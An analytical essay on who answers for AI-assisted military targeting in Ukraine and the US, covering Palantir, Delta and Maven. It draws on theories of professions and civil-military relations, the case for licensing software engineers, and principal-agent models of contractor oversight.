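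### Palantir and "most of the targeting"

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was the first head of a global business to meet President Volodymyr Zelensky after the invasion, and the company opened an office in Ukraine. In early 2023 Karp said Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". A company spokesperson told Reuters that its software helped Ukraine target tanks and artillery, among other things (Dastin, 2023).

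Karp did not define "most" or "responsible". He may have meant that most of the targets Ukraine attacked had passed through Palantir's software at some stage, or he may have been making the smaller claim that the software handled most of the intelligence planners used. Either could be counted, but no count is available to outsiders. The available figures describe other systems. They date from 2024 and 2025, when Delta was much more widely used than at the time of Karp's claim, and they come from a ministry with its own product to promote. They therefore do not refute what Karp said about early 2023, but they do make it a poor description of the war since.

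Karp may also have been including the Americans. The US staff in Germany who sent locations to Ukraine were using Palantir's Maven. If so, the company's software did help find a great many targets for Ukraine, but American analysts were operating it.

By 2026 Karp was claiming much less. In *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview published that May by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, he called the Ukrainian targeting system one of the most important in the world. He said, "Parts of that system are us", but added that the Ukrainians had built a large part of it. The outlet also quoted him as saying that Ukrainian teams used Palantir's basic software components to build things the company would never have built itself. According to the newsletter *Events in Ukraine*, Karp told a German audience that Ukrainians write and control almost all the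 code for targeting and air defence, and said, "We have no access". The newsletter's author suspects that Palantir serves the higher levels of planning and that Delta serves the units at the front.

That guess fits what Ukrainian officials have said. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukraine had integrated Palantir's technology into the planning of deep strikes inside Russia (Meduza, 2026). He also described a platform, built with Palantir, on which more than 100 companies were training over 80 AI models to detect and intercept aerial targets. Palantir's partners in the Ukrainian government now include the armed forces, the defence ministry, a military intelligence research institute and two civilian ministries. The company therefore matters a good deal to Ukraine, probably most in planning long-range strikes and supplying the tools others use to train models.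 The claim that it does most of the targeting remains unproven, and Karp no longer makes it in that form.

Palantir's change of tone also affects who would answer for an error. A company that takes credit for most of a country's targeting invites questions about the strikes that went wrong, while one with no access to the code can blame the Ukrainians who wrote it. Both statements helped Palantir with its audience at the time, since a buyer in 2023 might have wanted proof that the product worked in war, and by 2026 European governments wanted assurance that an American supplier would not control their data.

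After a bad strike, it may be difficult to tell whether the fault lies in Palantir's infrastructure or the Ukrainians' code. Suppose a Ukrainian planning tool shows a fuel depot at an address where there is now a bus garage. The tool could be at fault, or the layer beneath it could have wrongly matched two old records to one building. Ukrainian staff could inspect their own code, but they would probably need Palantir's engineers to explain the layer beneath. The defence ministry can complain to the company or stop using the product, but it cannot order a Palantir employee to testify to an internal inquiry unless a contract provides for it. Karp told UNITED24 Media that people using such a system must be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug", which again leaves the final decision to a Ukrainian.

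### Who decides what an army needs

In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues argue that companies like Palantir have changed how militaries decide what they need, as well as the equipment they use. Armies used to identify a problem and then invite companies to solve it. Now, they argue, technology companies increasingly tell militaries what the ideal battlefield looks like and sell them the products for it.

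Their argument starts from Ukraine's position in February 2022, when it had no software of its own that could combine intelligence in real time and so accepted what companies offered. By February 2024, at least 18 American technology companies were supporting its civilian needs or its war effort. Palantir had developed its platforms without a military tender, under a business model that favours speed and returns for investors. Officers may lack the technical knowledge to judge such a heavily marketed product. Palantir keeps proprietary control of the software after the sale, so the state cannot fully inspect part of the reasoning behind a decision that may kill civilians. The company's market value also depends on how well it seems to be doing in the war, so its interests can differ from its customer's. The authors conclude that authority is moving from the state to companies, which they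 regard as more serious than ordinary outsourcing.

The argument about inspection is persuasive and bears directly on who answers for a recommendation, because a commander cannot fully account for one if the reasons for it belong to somebody else. The claim that companies define the need has less support. The paper says that private companies sought to shape Ukraine's intelligence requirements, but it gives no example of a requirement that Ukraine adopted because a company had proposed it. Karp describes the influence running the other way, with Ukrainians using the software in ways the company had not foreseen. He is hardly a neutral witness, but his account is at least as specific as the paper's.

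They treat Delta as the counterexample, a system that grew out of wartime needs and let Ukraine keep "some sovereign control". That control is only partial because a foreign government or company could interrupt the system, even though the Ukrainian state owns it. Delta stores its data on servers abroad, which protects it from Russian missiles, and front-line units often reach it through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

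Delta's history also complicates the contrast between state and company, because the state did not define the need at the start there either. Volunteers saw what soldiers in Donbas lacked and built it, and the ministry took ownership years later. Taking Delta over gave the state the power to tell the engineers what to change and to make them explain what they had done, whereas it can only ask Palantir to do these things.

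### "Points of interest"

In February 2022 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, sent more than 300 people from the headquarters of the 18th Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden in Germany. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study of American intelligence sharing, describes the centre that developed there. Intelligence officers, planners, and communications and fire-control operators from the United States and allied countries drew up lists of priority targets, using material from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies. Much of the study's inside detail comes from a New York Times investigation of March 2025. According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, confirmed soon after the investigation that a joint headquarters had existed, and described it as a place to work out which weapons Ukraine needed for its planned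 operations.

Most of the technical staff worked for allied governments. Company engineers took part indirectly, through the detection models the staff used.

American officials used the terms "points of interest" on the ground and "tracks of interest" for aircraft and missiles in the air. They chose this wording because Washington feared that Russia would treat the United States as a party to the war and retaliate against NATO. The wording also mattered legally, because government lawyers and outside scholars asked whether the United States was supplying intelligence or taking part in decisions about what to hit. Jones concludes that the terminology built plausible deniability into the system.

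The vocabulary let officials make statements that were narrowly correct. In May 2022, after reports that American intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that the United States did not "participate in the targeting decisions of the Ukrainian military" or supply the locations of senior leaders on the battlefield (Handley 2022, *Pentagon denies helping Ukraine 'target' Russian generals*). According to Jones, the United States was reportedly supplying the locations of mobile Russian headquarters, and generals died in them. An officer could pass on the position of a command vehicle without mentioning who was inside.

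From May 2022 the staff in Wiesbaden, known as Task Force Dragon, sent Ukraine each target's coordinates and a priority level but did not disclose their sources. Someone who only reports locations has no reason to rank them. By ranking targets for an army that was looking for things to hit, the staff proposed what to attack first, which is a targeting recommendation whatever it is called.

The Ukrainians still made real decisions. In April 2022, on a routine call, American naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine sank it soon afterwards without telling the Americans of its plan, which angered and alarmed American officials. In that case, "point of interest" fairly described what the Americans thought they were handing over.

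American involvement in Ukraine's strikes grew as the war went on. Task Force Dragon reviewed Ukraine's target lists for the American HIMARS rocket launchers and advised where to place the launchers and when to fire. During the later campaign against Crimea, American and British officers oversaw nearly every part of each strike, down to the missiles' flight paths. In September 2024 the CIA helped Ukraine attack a munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles inside Russia, after the White House had approved an exception to its own rules. CIA officers worked out how many drones the attack needed and plotted their routes, and Ukraine decided whether to launch them.

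### Who answers for a shared location

The rules that bound the American officers, as Jones describes them, were mainly about escalation. They forbade sending locations inside Russia, even accurate ones, or the locations of the most senior Russian leaders. If a coordinate from Wiesbaden had been wrong and Ukrainian rockets had hit a clinic in occupied Donbas, the officer who sent it would not have broken these rules. Ordinary military discipline might still have applied to careless work, but the United States did not officially regard the coordinates it sent as targets.

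Ukraine would have had to answer first. In *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine*, Marchant (2022) argues that Ukraine must check a location even when an ally supplies it, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Task Force Dragon's practice made checking harder, because a Ukrainian officer who does not know whether a location came from a satellite, an intercepted call or an informant cannot judge how it might be wrong. The officer could send a drone to look, if one was within range and there was time to wait for it.

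The supplier faces less legal risk. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Yugoslavia, American jets bombed a bridge at Varvarin in Serbia, killing ten civilians and injuring about 30. The German air force had listed the bridge as a possible target, and the victims' families sought compensation in the German courts but lost. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the listing was only a "temporary and abstract assessment", because others would decide whether and when to attack.

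A wrong entry can still do damage. Marchant cites a 2016 coalition air strike near Deir ez-Zor in Syria, which hit forces aligned with the Syrian government. Investigators found that an early misidentification had influenced the judgement of those who handled the target over the next several days and many shift changes.

The Varvarin reasoning also fits the war in Ukraine less well the more directly the allies were involved in a strike. A bridge on a long list may never be attacked, but a launcher that is ready to fire probably will be if its coordinates have been ranked. The people who calculate a missile's flight path also look very much like people who plan an attack. Marchant notes that the law's duty of care covers those who plan or decide on attacks, and that the duty to call one off extends to anyone with the authority and practical means to do so. Marchant was writing in May 2022,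 when the public knew little about Wiesbaden, and thought that general information on troop movements would not make the supplier liable, but this does not mean that supplying intelligence never could.

Writing in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* the same month, Michael Schmitt considered it plainly lawful to share intelligence for particular attacks because doing so helps a country defend itself. If Ukraine used the intelligence for an unlawful attack, whether the United States was complicit would depend on what it intended and knew. Milanovic, in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, argues that wilful blindness should count too, so a state could not escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding the facts. An honest mistake in the coordinates would not meet that standard. This kind of complicity applies to states,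 so even a successful claim against the United States would not identify the analyst or engineer who produced the location.

Task Force Dragon ended its mission in October 2022. A permanent body took over, which grew to 430 people from the American and allied armed forces and continued to share intelligence. By then, Ukraine had built enough intelligence capacity of its own for its commanders to act more independently.

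### Delta goes abroad

In November 2026 the defence ministers of Ukraine and Germany, Evgeniy Khmara and Boris Pistorius, signed a letter of intent that will make Germany the first foreign country to use Delta (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026). Under a scheme called DELTA Lab, partner countries will be able to adapt the system to their own forces and help write new features. Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data. Delta's technology chief told a NATO conference that other countries were waiting and that the first would get the system in 2027 (Allison, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, 2026).

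The letter of intent leaves most of the difficult details unsettled. A feature written in Kyiv and modified in Germany will have developers in two ministries. Detection models that Ukrainian engineers trained on data from the war in Donbas may need retraining for other terrain, and the Germans will have to test them without the data showing where they failed before. If a German officer finds that Delta has marked a depot in the wrong place, some of the engineers who can explain why will work for the Ukrainian defence ministry, and the officer will have no more power to question them than a Ukrainian commander has to question a Palantir engineer.

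## Which profession controls the work

A hospital can dismiss a careless surgeon, but a state medical board can stop that surgeon from operating at any hospital in the state. The board has this power because American law reserves surgery for doctors and lets doctors judge one another's work. Palantir can dismiss an engineer whose mistake contributed to a wrongful strike, and Ukraine's defence ministry can do the same with its own staff. Whether anyone could bar that engineer from similar work elsewhere depends on whether software engineers form a profession as doctors do, and on how much of the targeting work they now do.

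In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott studied professions through the work they control. Earlier sociologists had decided what counted as a profession by checking an occupation against a list of features, such as long training, a code of ethics and a licence. Occupations compete to control tasks, and Abbott called an occupation's recognised claim to a kind of work its jurisdiction. When one occupation gains control of a task, another usually loses it, so he studied them together.

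One of his cases concerns personal unhappiness. In the nineteenth century, troubled Americans often turned to a clergyman. Neurologists and later psychiatrists developed theories about the causes of such troubles. The clergy had no comparable theories, and by the 1920s some ministers were learning psychiatrists' methods. Ministers still saw many of the same people, but psychiatrists now decided what was wrong with them.

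### Three acts and several kinds of settlement

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, the professional first assembles a picture of the case by deciding which facts belong to it, which Abbott calls colligation, and then classifies that picture as one of the problems the profession recognises. Treatment is what the professional does about the problem or tells others to do. Inference is the reasoning between the two, and it matters most when the diagnosis leaves the treatment open. A doctor needs little inference to prescribe for a common infection, but a great deal to decide whether to operate on a frail patient with two illnesses.

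A profession's hold on its work can be weakened by too little inference or too much. If the step from diagnosis to treatment is routine, lower-paid workers or machines can take it over. If every case needs a fresh judgement, outsiders may start to suspect that the professionals are guessing.

Occupations claim control over work in the workplace, before the public and in law. Legal boundaries between occupations are sharp and change slowly, but people at work cover for one another and pick up one another's skills. A nurse with twenty years on a ward may guide a new doctor, although the law and patients' families regard the doctor as in charge. Disputes over control end in settlements, and the table applies five kinds of settlement to a targeting headquarters.

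| Settlement | Familiar example | In a targeting headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the task | Surgeons and operations | Officers and military analysts write, run and judge the software themselves |
| Subordination | Nurses working under doctors | Engineers change only what officers tell them to change |
| Divided labour | Architects and structural engineers | Engineers answer for detection, and officers answer for the decision to strike |
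| Control of the knowledge, while others also practise | Psychiatry and the many kinds of therapist who use its ideas | Engineers control the rules inside the software, and officers use it |
| Advisory role | Clergy explaining what an illness means | Engineers may warn officers, who are free to ignore them |

Abbott also describes occupations that do the same work for different clients. If Palantir serves Ukraine's higher headquarters and Delta serves the units at the front, as the newsletter *Events in Ukraine* supposes, their builders have divided the work by client.

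### Armed forces and the companies they hire

When the US Army shrank after the Cold War, some officers feared that it was ceasing to be a profession. A research project led by Don Snider, who had taught at West Point, used Abbott's theory to examine the problem and produced two books, in 2002 and 2005. The political scientist Deborah Avant wrote about outsourcing for the project. *Military Professionalism & Private Military Contractors* (Efflandt 2014) quotes her argument, which it dates to 2004, that the Army had handed contractors tasks crucial to its own future. She argued that this let private companies compete with the Army to shape the next generation of soldiers and left the Army less able to carry out missions alone.

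Policymakers turned to companies to train foreign armies because missions had multiplied while the forces shrank, according to Foreign Policy in Focus, which found no clear evidence that this saved money. This cause fits Abbott's theory that rival occupations move in when a profession can't meet the demand for its services. *Not My Job* (Latham 2008) reports that companies also wrote Army doctrine, including its doctrine on contracting. Latham agrees with Avant that such outsourcing weakened the Army's control over its professional identity and its internal system of discipline.

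Avant was writing about training and doctrine, and many of the people the companies hired for that work had learned it while serving in the military. MPRI, one of the main training firms, kept a database of 10,000 potential recruits, nearly all with significant military experience. These contractors sold the Army knowledge it already had. An engineer who trains a computer-vision model usually brings knowledge the Army never had, which officers are less able to judge. Avant's warning may therefore apply better to targeting software than to the work she described.

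Repair work is a closer comparison. The Army relied on contractors to maintain its Fox vehicles, which detect chemical weapons, and Latham quotes a division commander who complained, "I can't change a tire on the Fox until a contractor shows up." But armies can take work back. Each brigade equipped with Stryker armoured vehicles had 45 contractors to maintain them until 2005, when the Army decided to replace the contractors with 71 soldiers. The change raised doubts about whether the Army could find enough competent mechanics.

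Efflandt, a US Army colonel, applied Abbott's theory to armed security companies in Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued that the companies were competing with the military for its central task, using lethal force for the state. In March 2009 the Pentagon and the State Department employed about 21,000 private security staff in the two countries, which he equated to six combat brigades. Their duties were officially defensive, but they guarded the convoys and bases that insurgents attacked.

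Efflandt's most useful finding is that law and practice moved in opposite directions. In its defence act for the 2009 fiscal year, Congress expressed the view that security contractors in combat areas should not perform inherently governmental functions, meaning work that only government personnel may do. But contractors did not count towards the limits on troop numbers, so commanders who needed more guards hired them. He adds that the quality of work varies while professions compete for control of it, because no single profession can police everyone doing it.

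His case has some weak points. It covers only armed guards, roughly a tenth of the contract workforce, and relies heavily on their numbers. Headcount can be a poor measure of control, since a dozen engineers might affect every target on a map while thousands of guards can have no say in how an army fights. He also says the companies meet Abbott's criteria for an emerging profession, yet concludes that the contest is undecided. Schaub and Franke, in *Contractors as Military Professionals?*, doubted in 2009–10 that security contractors could form a profession at all. They found that the firms and their staff were too varied to share an identity easily, and that contractors' loyalties were divided at best because they answered to an employer.

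In *Framing the Future of the US Military Profession*, Lacquement and Galvin (2022) proposed a successor to Snider's project that would cover all the armed services. They argue that questions about the military's identity as a profession still matter, but that it is now more pressing to work out which expertise it needs and which tasks belong to it. In an interview about the monograph, Galvin said that the earlier work had concentrated on competition, neglected collaboration, and paid too little attention to groups whose work crosses professional boundaries, such as military doctors, lawyers and chaplains. Lacquement said that the military has to negotiate with civilian leaders and society over what its work is, rather than simply declare it.

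This is a research agenda, so it offers no evidence on how any particular contest has turned out. It mentions cyberspace and other new technology but does not discuss software engineers. Its point about collaboration is still relevant to Maven, where soldiers and engineers have mostly worked as partners. The 18th Airborne Corps wanted the software to succeed as much as its suppliers did, and nobody there set out to take anyone's job. Tasks can still pass from one profession to another when the two cooperate, perhaps less noticeably than when they are in open dispute.

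### Who diagnoses the target

Suppose a drone films a walled yard where six lorries park every night. Colligation means deciding which other evidence belongs to the case, such as last month's satellite image, an intercepted phone call, and an old business register that lists a bus company at the address. Classification means deciding whether to call the yard a missile supply point or a transport firm. Inference covers whether losing the yard would hurt the enemy, whether the lorries will still be there tomorrow, how many civilians live nearby, and whether an attack would be lawful. Treatment is the decision to strike a particular point with a particular weapon at a particular hour, or to leave the yard alone.

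Without software, an intelligence analyst would make the diagnosis. A targeting officer, a lawyer and the commander would share the inference, and weapons specialists would work out the treatment. With Maven, engineers have done much of the colligation before anyone looks at the yard, by connecting the data sources and writing the rules that match records to places. A detector makes the first classification by marking the lorries, and at the treatment stage an algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons.

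The software team now performs part of the diagnosis by writing a general rule for all yards. The analyst still has to confirm the result and can reject a mark that identifies a car as a missile launcher. But if the matching rule has failed to attach the bus company's record to the yard, the analyst sees nothing wrong.

Officers still do most of the inference, but language models are starting to do some of it. A model that reports a nightly pattern of lorries is still describing facts, but one that says which of forty yards matters most to the enemy's missile supply is making an inference. Time pressure in a busy targeting cell also weakens officers' control of inference. Staff who have seconds for each decision need a rule that leads straight from a label to an action, and in Abbott's view a profession is likely to lose work that becomes this routine.

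Makers of medical scanners influence every diagnosis, yet nobody thinks that they practise medicine. The comparison with embedded engineers has some force, but regulators examine a scanner before hospitals may use it, radiologists have their own published standards for reading the images, and the manufacturer's staff do not normally retrain the machine overnight for the next day's patients. Maven's engineers did retrain its models overnight in 2022. An embedded engineer may therefore change the basis of a targeting recommendation while officers are still considering it.

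### Subordination on paper and at the screen

Officially, engineers are subordinate to the military. Officers state what they need, a contract or a manager directs the engineers to provide it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Practice often matches this description. The 18th Airborne Corps set its developers' goals. Both its soldiers and the special operators in Somalia switched off software they distrusted, and this ability to refuse the engineers' product still gives the military considerable power over them.

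Switching software off is a crude form of control, though. A doctor supervising a nurse can explain what the nurse should have done differently because much of their training overlaps. A targeting officer supervising an engineer can say that the map shows too many false alarms, but may not know whether the cause is the threshold, the training images or a badly matched database. The officer depends on the engineer to find the fault, much as the division commander depended on a contractor to change a tyre.

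The arrangement therefore mixes two of the settlements Abbott describes between professions. Officers direct engineers as subordinates when they decide what to build and whether to keep using it. But engineers and their companies hold much of the knowledge behind the criteria that determine what appears on the screen, and officers work with that knowledge. The senior profession normally controls the knowledge, as psychiatrists did when they supplied theories to clergy. Here the engineers may control it, although they are officially subordinate. The balance probably differs between headquarters, and no published account shows how often officers set thresholds themselves.

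A commander could find out who has control by asking a targeting officer what the current threshold is, why it has that value, and whether the cell can change it without the supplier. If the officer can answer the first two questions and the answer to the third is yes, the engineers are subordinate in practice. If NATO soldiers build their own applications on Palantir's models, as NATO's Maven task force plans, officers will gain control of the interface sooner than of the underlying diagnosis.

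In his public statement about "most of the targeting in Ukraine," Alex Karp plainly claimed jurisdiction over that work for his company, Palantir, although he has since given the Ukrainians much more of the credit. The law has changed much less than these public claims, and it still assigns the decision to the commander.

### Can software engineers discipline one another?

Several people who work on a target folder answer to an authority other than their immediate boss. A military lawyer needs a licence to practise law, and the bar that granted it can take it away. Officers are subject to military law throughout active duty, and Schaub and Franke note that it still binds those who retire and keep their commissions. Analysts who measure coordinates need a certificate, which the military can withdraw. The company engineer has an employer and probably a security clearance, but no professional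 body can end the engineer's career.

The United States has tried licensing software engineers, with little effect. Texas began in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing the following year, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The national council that sets examinations for professional engineers introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it after 2019, by which time only 81 people had taken it. Many states also let engineers in industry work on their employer's products without a licence, so someone who designs missiles may not need one, even in a long-established branch of engineering.

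The profession's ethical rules are voluntary in the same way. A code that the Association for Computing Machinery and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' Computer Society adopted in 1999 tells software engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. The association can expel a member, but engineers can work without belonging to it, so an expelled engineer could keep working. Google's employees had more effect on Maven in 2018, when they protested and the company withdrew. They used their power as employees to influence the company's choice of customer, not to judge whether a colleague's work was competent.

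US courts have mostly declined to treat bad software as malpractice, meaning a professional's failure to meet the standard of competent colleagues. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company had bought a computer system for tasks such as accounts and stock records, but several of the promised functions never worked. The company asked a federal court in New Jersey to recognise "computer malpractice". The judge refused, reasoning that work does not carry greater liability merely because it is technically complex and important to business. The company still won damages for breach of warranty.

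Another federal judge in New Jersey gave a fuller reason in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). The judge reasoned that clients place unusual trust in professionals because licensing rules and professional standards bind them. Computer consultants had no similar rules or standards, so they owed their customers only what the contract and ordinary negligence law required. In one exception, *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), an appeals court held an accounting firm to a professional standard in choosing a client's computer system, partly because accountants had written standards for such advice.

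The reasoning in the Staten Island case is close to circular. Software engineers have no licences partly because their field resisted licensing, and courts then decline to treat them as professionals because they have no licences. These disputes were also between businesses, which could have negotiated better contracts. A family living beside a target has no contract with the company that trained the detector, so it cannot use the remedy the judges thought sufficient.

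In a 2025 article for the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed requiring AI engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial products. They would undergo standard training, prove their competence, and follow binding technical and ethical rules. Professional tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and engineers who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose the right to practise. Sharma thinks individual engineers are the best people to influence, because companies profit from speed and governments lack the expertise to regulate design in detail.

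Her main example is medical. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools during the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none of them ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Transportation Command's logistics apps had a 24-hour deadline for first versions. A licensed engineer given the same deadline for a targeting tool would have a professional reason to refuse. An unlicensed engineer can object but may be replaced by somebody more willing.

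Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has suggested judging software engineers by a professional standard in malpractice cases, but Sharma reports that he doubts this would suit AI engineers. The field is young and its members have not agreed on what competent work looks like, so a tribunal would have little to judge an engineer against. She replies that engineers would reach agreement by organising as a profession. The history of medicine gives her some support, since American states were licensing doctors in the nineteenth century, before most effective drugs existed. It also shows the risk of organising early, because the first licensing boards enforced much medical opinion that later proved wrong.

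Licensing also lets those inside a trade limit competition. Sharma acknowledges this danger and proposes safeguards. She argues that even harsh critics of professions accept them where the work needs great expertise, customers cannot judge its quality, and mistakes affect the wider public. Targeting software meets all three conditions. But her proposal covers commercial products, and a legislature that adopted it might well exempt defence work, as states have exempted much industrial engineering. A tribunal would also need evidence, which could be hard to get. Maven's detection performance has been classified, the families of people killed would rarely know that a particular engineer had changed a particular setting, and colleagues who did know could be breaking the law if they described it in a complaint.

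A licensing requirement would not cover some of the people and systems that now write the tools. It could apply to a company's engineer, and perhaps to a government civilian. If it applied to soldiers, the sergeants who build applications in an afternoon would have to qualify for a licence or stop building them. The threat of losing a career cannot deter an AI agent, so the rules would have to require a licensed person to approve its code, and that person might have to review hundreds of changes a day.

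Licensing would also strengthen the engineers' claim to the work. Since 2011, US law has required outside bodies to certify that security companies meet professional standards. Efflandt considers this a loss for the military because it moved authority over the training and knowledge of armed work outside the armed forces. Licensing could do the same for targeting software. An officer who wanted to loosen a threshold might need a licensed engineer's consent, and the engineer could refuse, as a surgeon can when a hospital manager asks for an unsafe operation. The commander would still be responsible for the strike but would have less control over the list of targets.

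## Who can check whom

No professional body can strike off a careless software engineer, so any check on an engineer in a targeting cell has to come from the people who hire, supervise and pay for the work. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem, which is how elected leaders stay in charge of officers who know far more about war than they do and who have the weapons. Samuel Huntington, Morris Janowitz and Peter Feaver each offered an explanation, and Feaver's is the easiest to extend to a company.

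### Obedience in return for autonomy

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington described a bargain between civilian leaders and officers. Civilian leaders decide whether to go to war and what the war is for, and officers obey those decisions and stay out of party politics. In return, civilians let officers run military affairs as experts. Huntington called this objective control. He thought the autonomy would make officers more professional, and that professional officers would see obedience as part of their calling. Under what he called subjective control, by contrast, a civilian group keeps the army obedient by making it share the group's politics.

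The bargain between civilians and officers assumes that officers make the decisions civilians leave alone. In a headquarters that runs on Maven, engineers make some of those decisions. An officer who decides how certain the staff must be before they call a building a missile store has sworn an oath and can face a court-martial. A company engineer who sets the detector's threshold exercises some of the same autonomy without having accepted the officer's obligations under the bargain.

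Janowitz, a sociologist, argued in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that nobody could neatly separate military from political decisions, because in an age of nuclear weapons and limited wars a small choice on the battlefield could have large political effects. He wanted officers to understand politics and stay close to the society they served. On this view, a confidence threshold is a proper concern of civilian leaders, since it affects how many mistaken strikes a government will risk for each real target. Janowitz might also have welcomed civilians in the headquarters, though a few engineers from one company are a narrow sample of society.

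Both writers relied heavily on officers' own values. Feaver thought those values explained too little. He also pointed out that Huntington had expected the United States to struggle in the Cold War unless its liberal society became more conservative. Society did not become more conservative, but the armed forces stayed strong and obedient.

### Gain, detection and penalty

Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, borrowed his approach from economics. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he treated civilian leaders as a principal, who needs work done, and the military as an agent, whose work the principal cannot fully watch. A homeowner and a builder have the same relationship. In Feaver's terms, an agent "works" by doing the job as the principal wants and "shirks" by doing it some other way. An officer can be busy and still be shirking, for instance by exaggerating the forces an operation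 would need or lobbying Congress behind the president's back.

Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers, which costs time and money, and whether to punish them. In its simplest form, Feaver's condition is that an agent departs from instructions when:

gain from departing > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a command requires its staff to test any new detector setting on recorded footage before using it. An officer who skips the test gains 5 points of personal advantage, because it saves a night's work and makes the targeting cell look quick, but would lose 50 points if reprimanded. If reviewers catch one skipped test in five, the expected penalty is 10 points and the officer runs the test, but if they catch only one in twenty, it falls to 2.5 points and the officer skips it.

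The penalty matters only if the agent expects to suffer it. Feaver argued that officers resisted civilian wishes more in the 1990s than during the Cold War partly because they did not expect President Bill Clinton to punish them. But officers also disagreed more with civilian leaders by then, so they had more to gain from resisting, and the history cannot show how much the weaker threat of punishment mattered by itself. The condition also leaves out conscience, since plenty of officers and engineers would run the test with nobody checking.

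### A second agent that knows more

Suppose a company's contract requires the same test. Skipping it would save the company $1 million in engineers' time, and the company expects another $40 million in profit if it keeps the contract.

| Agent | Gain from skipping the test | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer whose reviewers check often | 5 points | 20% | 50 points | 10 points | Runs the test |
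| Officer whose reviewers seldom check | 5 points | 5% | 50 points | 2.5 points | Skips it |
| Company that would lose the contract | $1 million | 20% | $40 million | $8 million | Runs the test |
| Company that the customer cannot replace | $1 million | 20% | $2 million (a withheld payment) | $0.4 million | Skips it |
| Company that would lose the contract, but whose work the customer cannot judge | $1 million | 2% | $40 million | $0.8 million | Skips it |

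To deter breaches, the customer needs to catch only one in forty if the company stands to lose $40 million, but half of them if the worst outcome for the company is a withheld payment of $2 million.

An officer who oversees engineers is most likely to be in the position described in the last row. When the map shows more yellow boxes than it did the day before, the officer may be unable to tell whether the cause is a careless update or more enemy activity, while the company's engineers can find out.

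Detecting a breach and punishing it also fall to different people. The targeting officer sits beside the engineer and may notice a problem, but only a contracting officer, who usually works elsewhere, can change or end the contract. The contracting officer hears about the problem second-hand, and any penalty falls on the company, which decides whether the engineer faces any consequences.

In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University argue that AI systems now filter the information and options that reach commanders. They recommend that commanders still be responsible for decisions influenced by AI. That keeps one person answerable, but in Feaver's terms it punishes a supervisor for the work of an agent the supervisor cannot properly monitor. It would be fairer if commanders could also inspect how the AI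 filters information, and Annett and Giordano do call for training commanders to evaluate AI critically.

Efflandt also used Feaver's theory to argue that when civilian leaders can hire companies to do military work, they have less reason to settle their differences with the military. He had armed security firms in mind, but the argument applies to targeting. If generals say that checking a list of targets will take six weeks, and a supplier says its software can do it in one, a defense secretary may find it easier to believe the supplier. The officers' advice then carries less weight, although Huntington's bargain depends on civilians taking it seriously.

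Two agents can also check each other. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms they distrusted, and a separate contractor tested the software. The government can also hire independent testers who know as much as the supplier, which would raise the chance of detecting problems. But in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 to 45, according to Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military*.

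Feaver's model also misses problems that arise when the principal and both agents want the same thing. Commanders, engineers and companies have all had reasons to want faster targeting. If everyone in the headquarters prefers speed, nobody is shirking when the software sends analysts more targets than they can check. The people who live near the targets are not principals, so better monitoring would help them only as far as the Pentagon wanted to protect them.

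### Dependence on one supplier

In May 2023 the Pentagon published a redacted notice explaining why it was buying the Maven Smart System from Palantir without competition. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports that the contract was worth $13 million and followed a $91.2 million Palantir contract that ran from September 2020 to November 2022. Officials wrote that rival systems did not meet the requirement because they would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations".

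That is a sensible reason, and it becomes stronger every year that Palantir keeps the work. Each new data feed makes Maven more useful and gives a rival one more connection to rebuild. More than 100,000 people now use the system and would have to learn another. Even if Palantir behaves well, a threat to replace it becomes weaker as the company succeeds.

The Pentagon can still hurt Palantir by ordering less than the contract allows, hiring other firms to build new features, or criticising it in public, which might worry its other customers and investors. But an officer who wanted to drop Maven after a bad recommendation would have to say what the headquarters would immediately use instead.

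Some newer ways of buying software also make a supplier harder to monitor. Under an Other Transaction agreement, the Pentagon can skip its standard contracting rules and move a successful prototype straight into production. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that the Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, and that they became its preferred method for buying software after a directive from Hegseth in 2025. The law that requires competition does not apply to these agreements, so officials do not have to justify choosing a single supplier, which they did for Maven in 2023.

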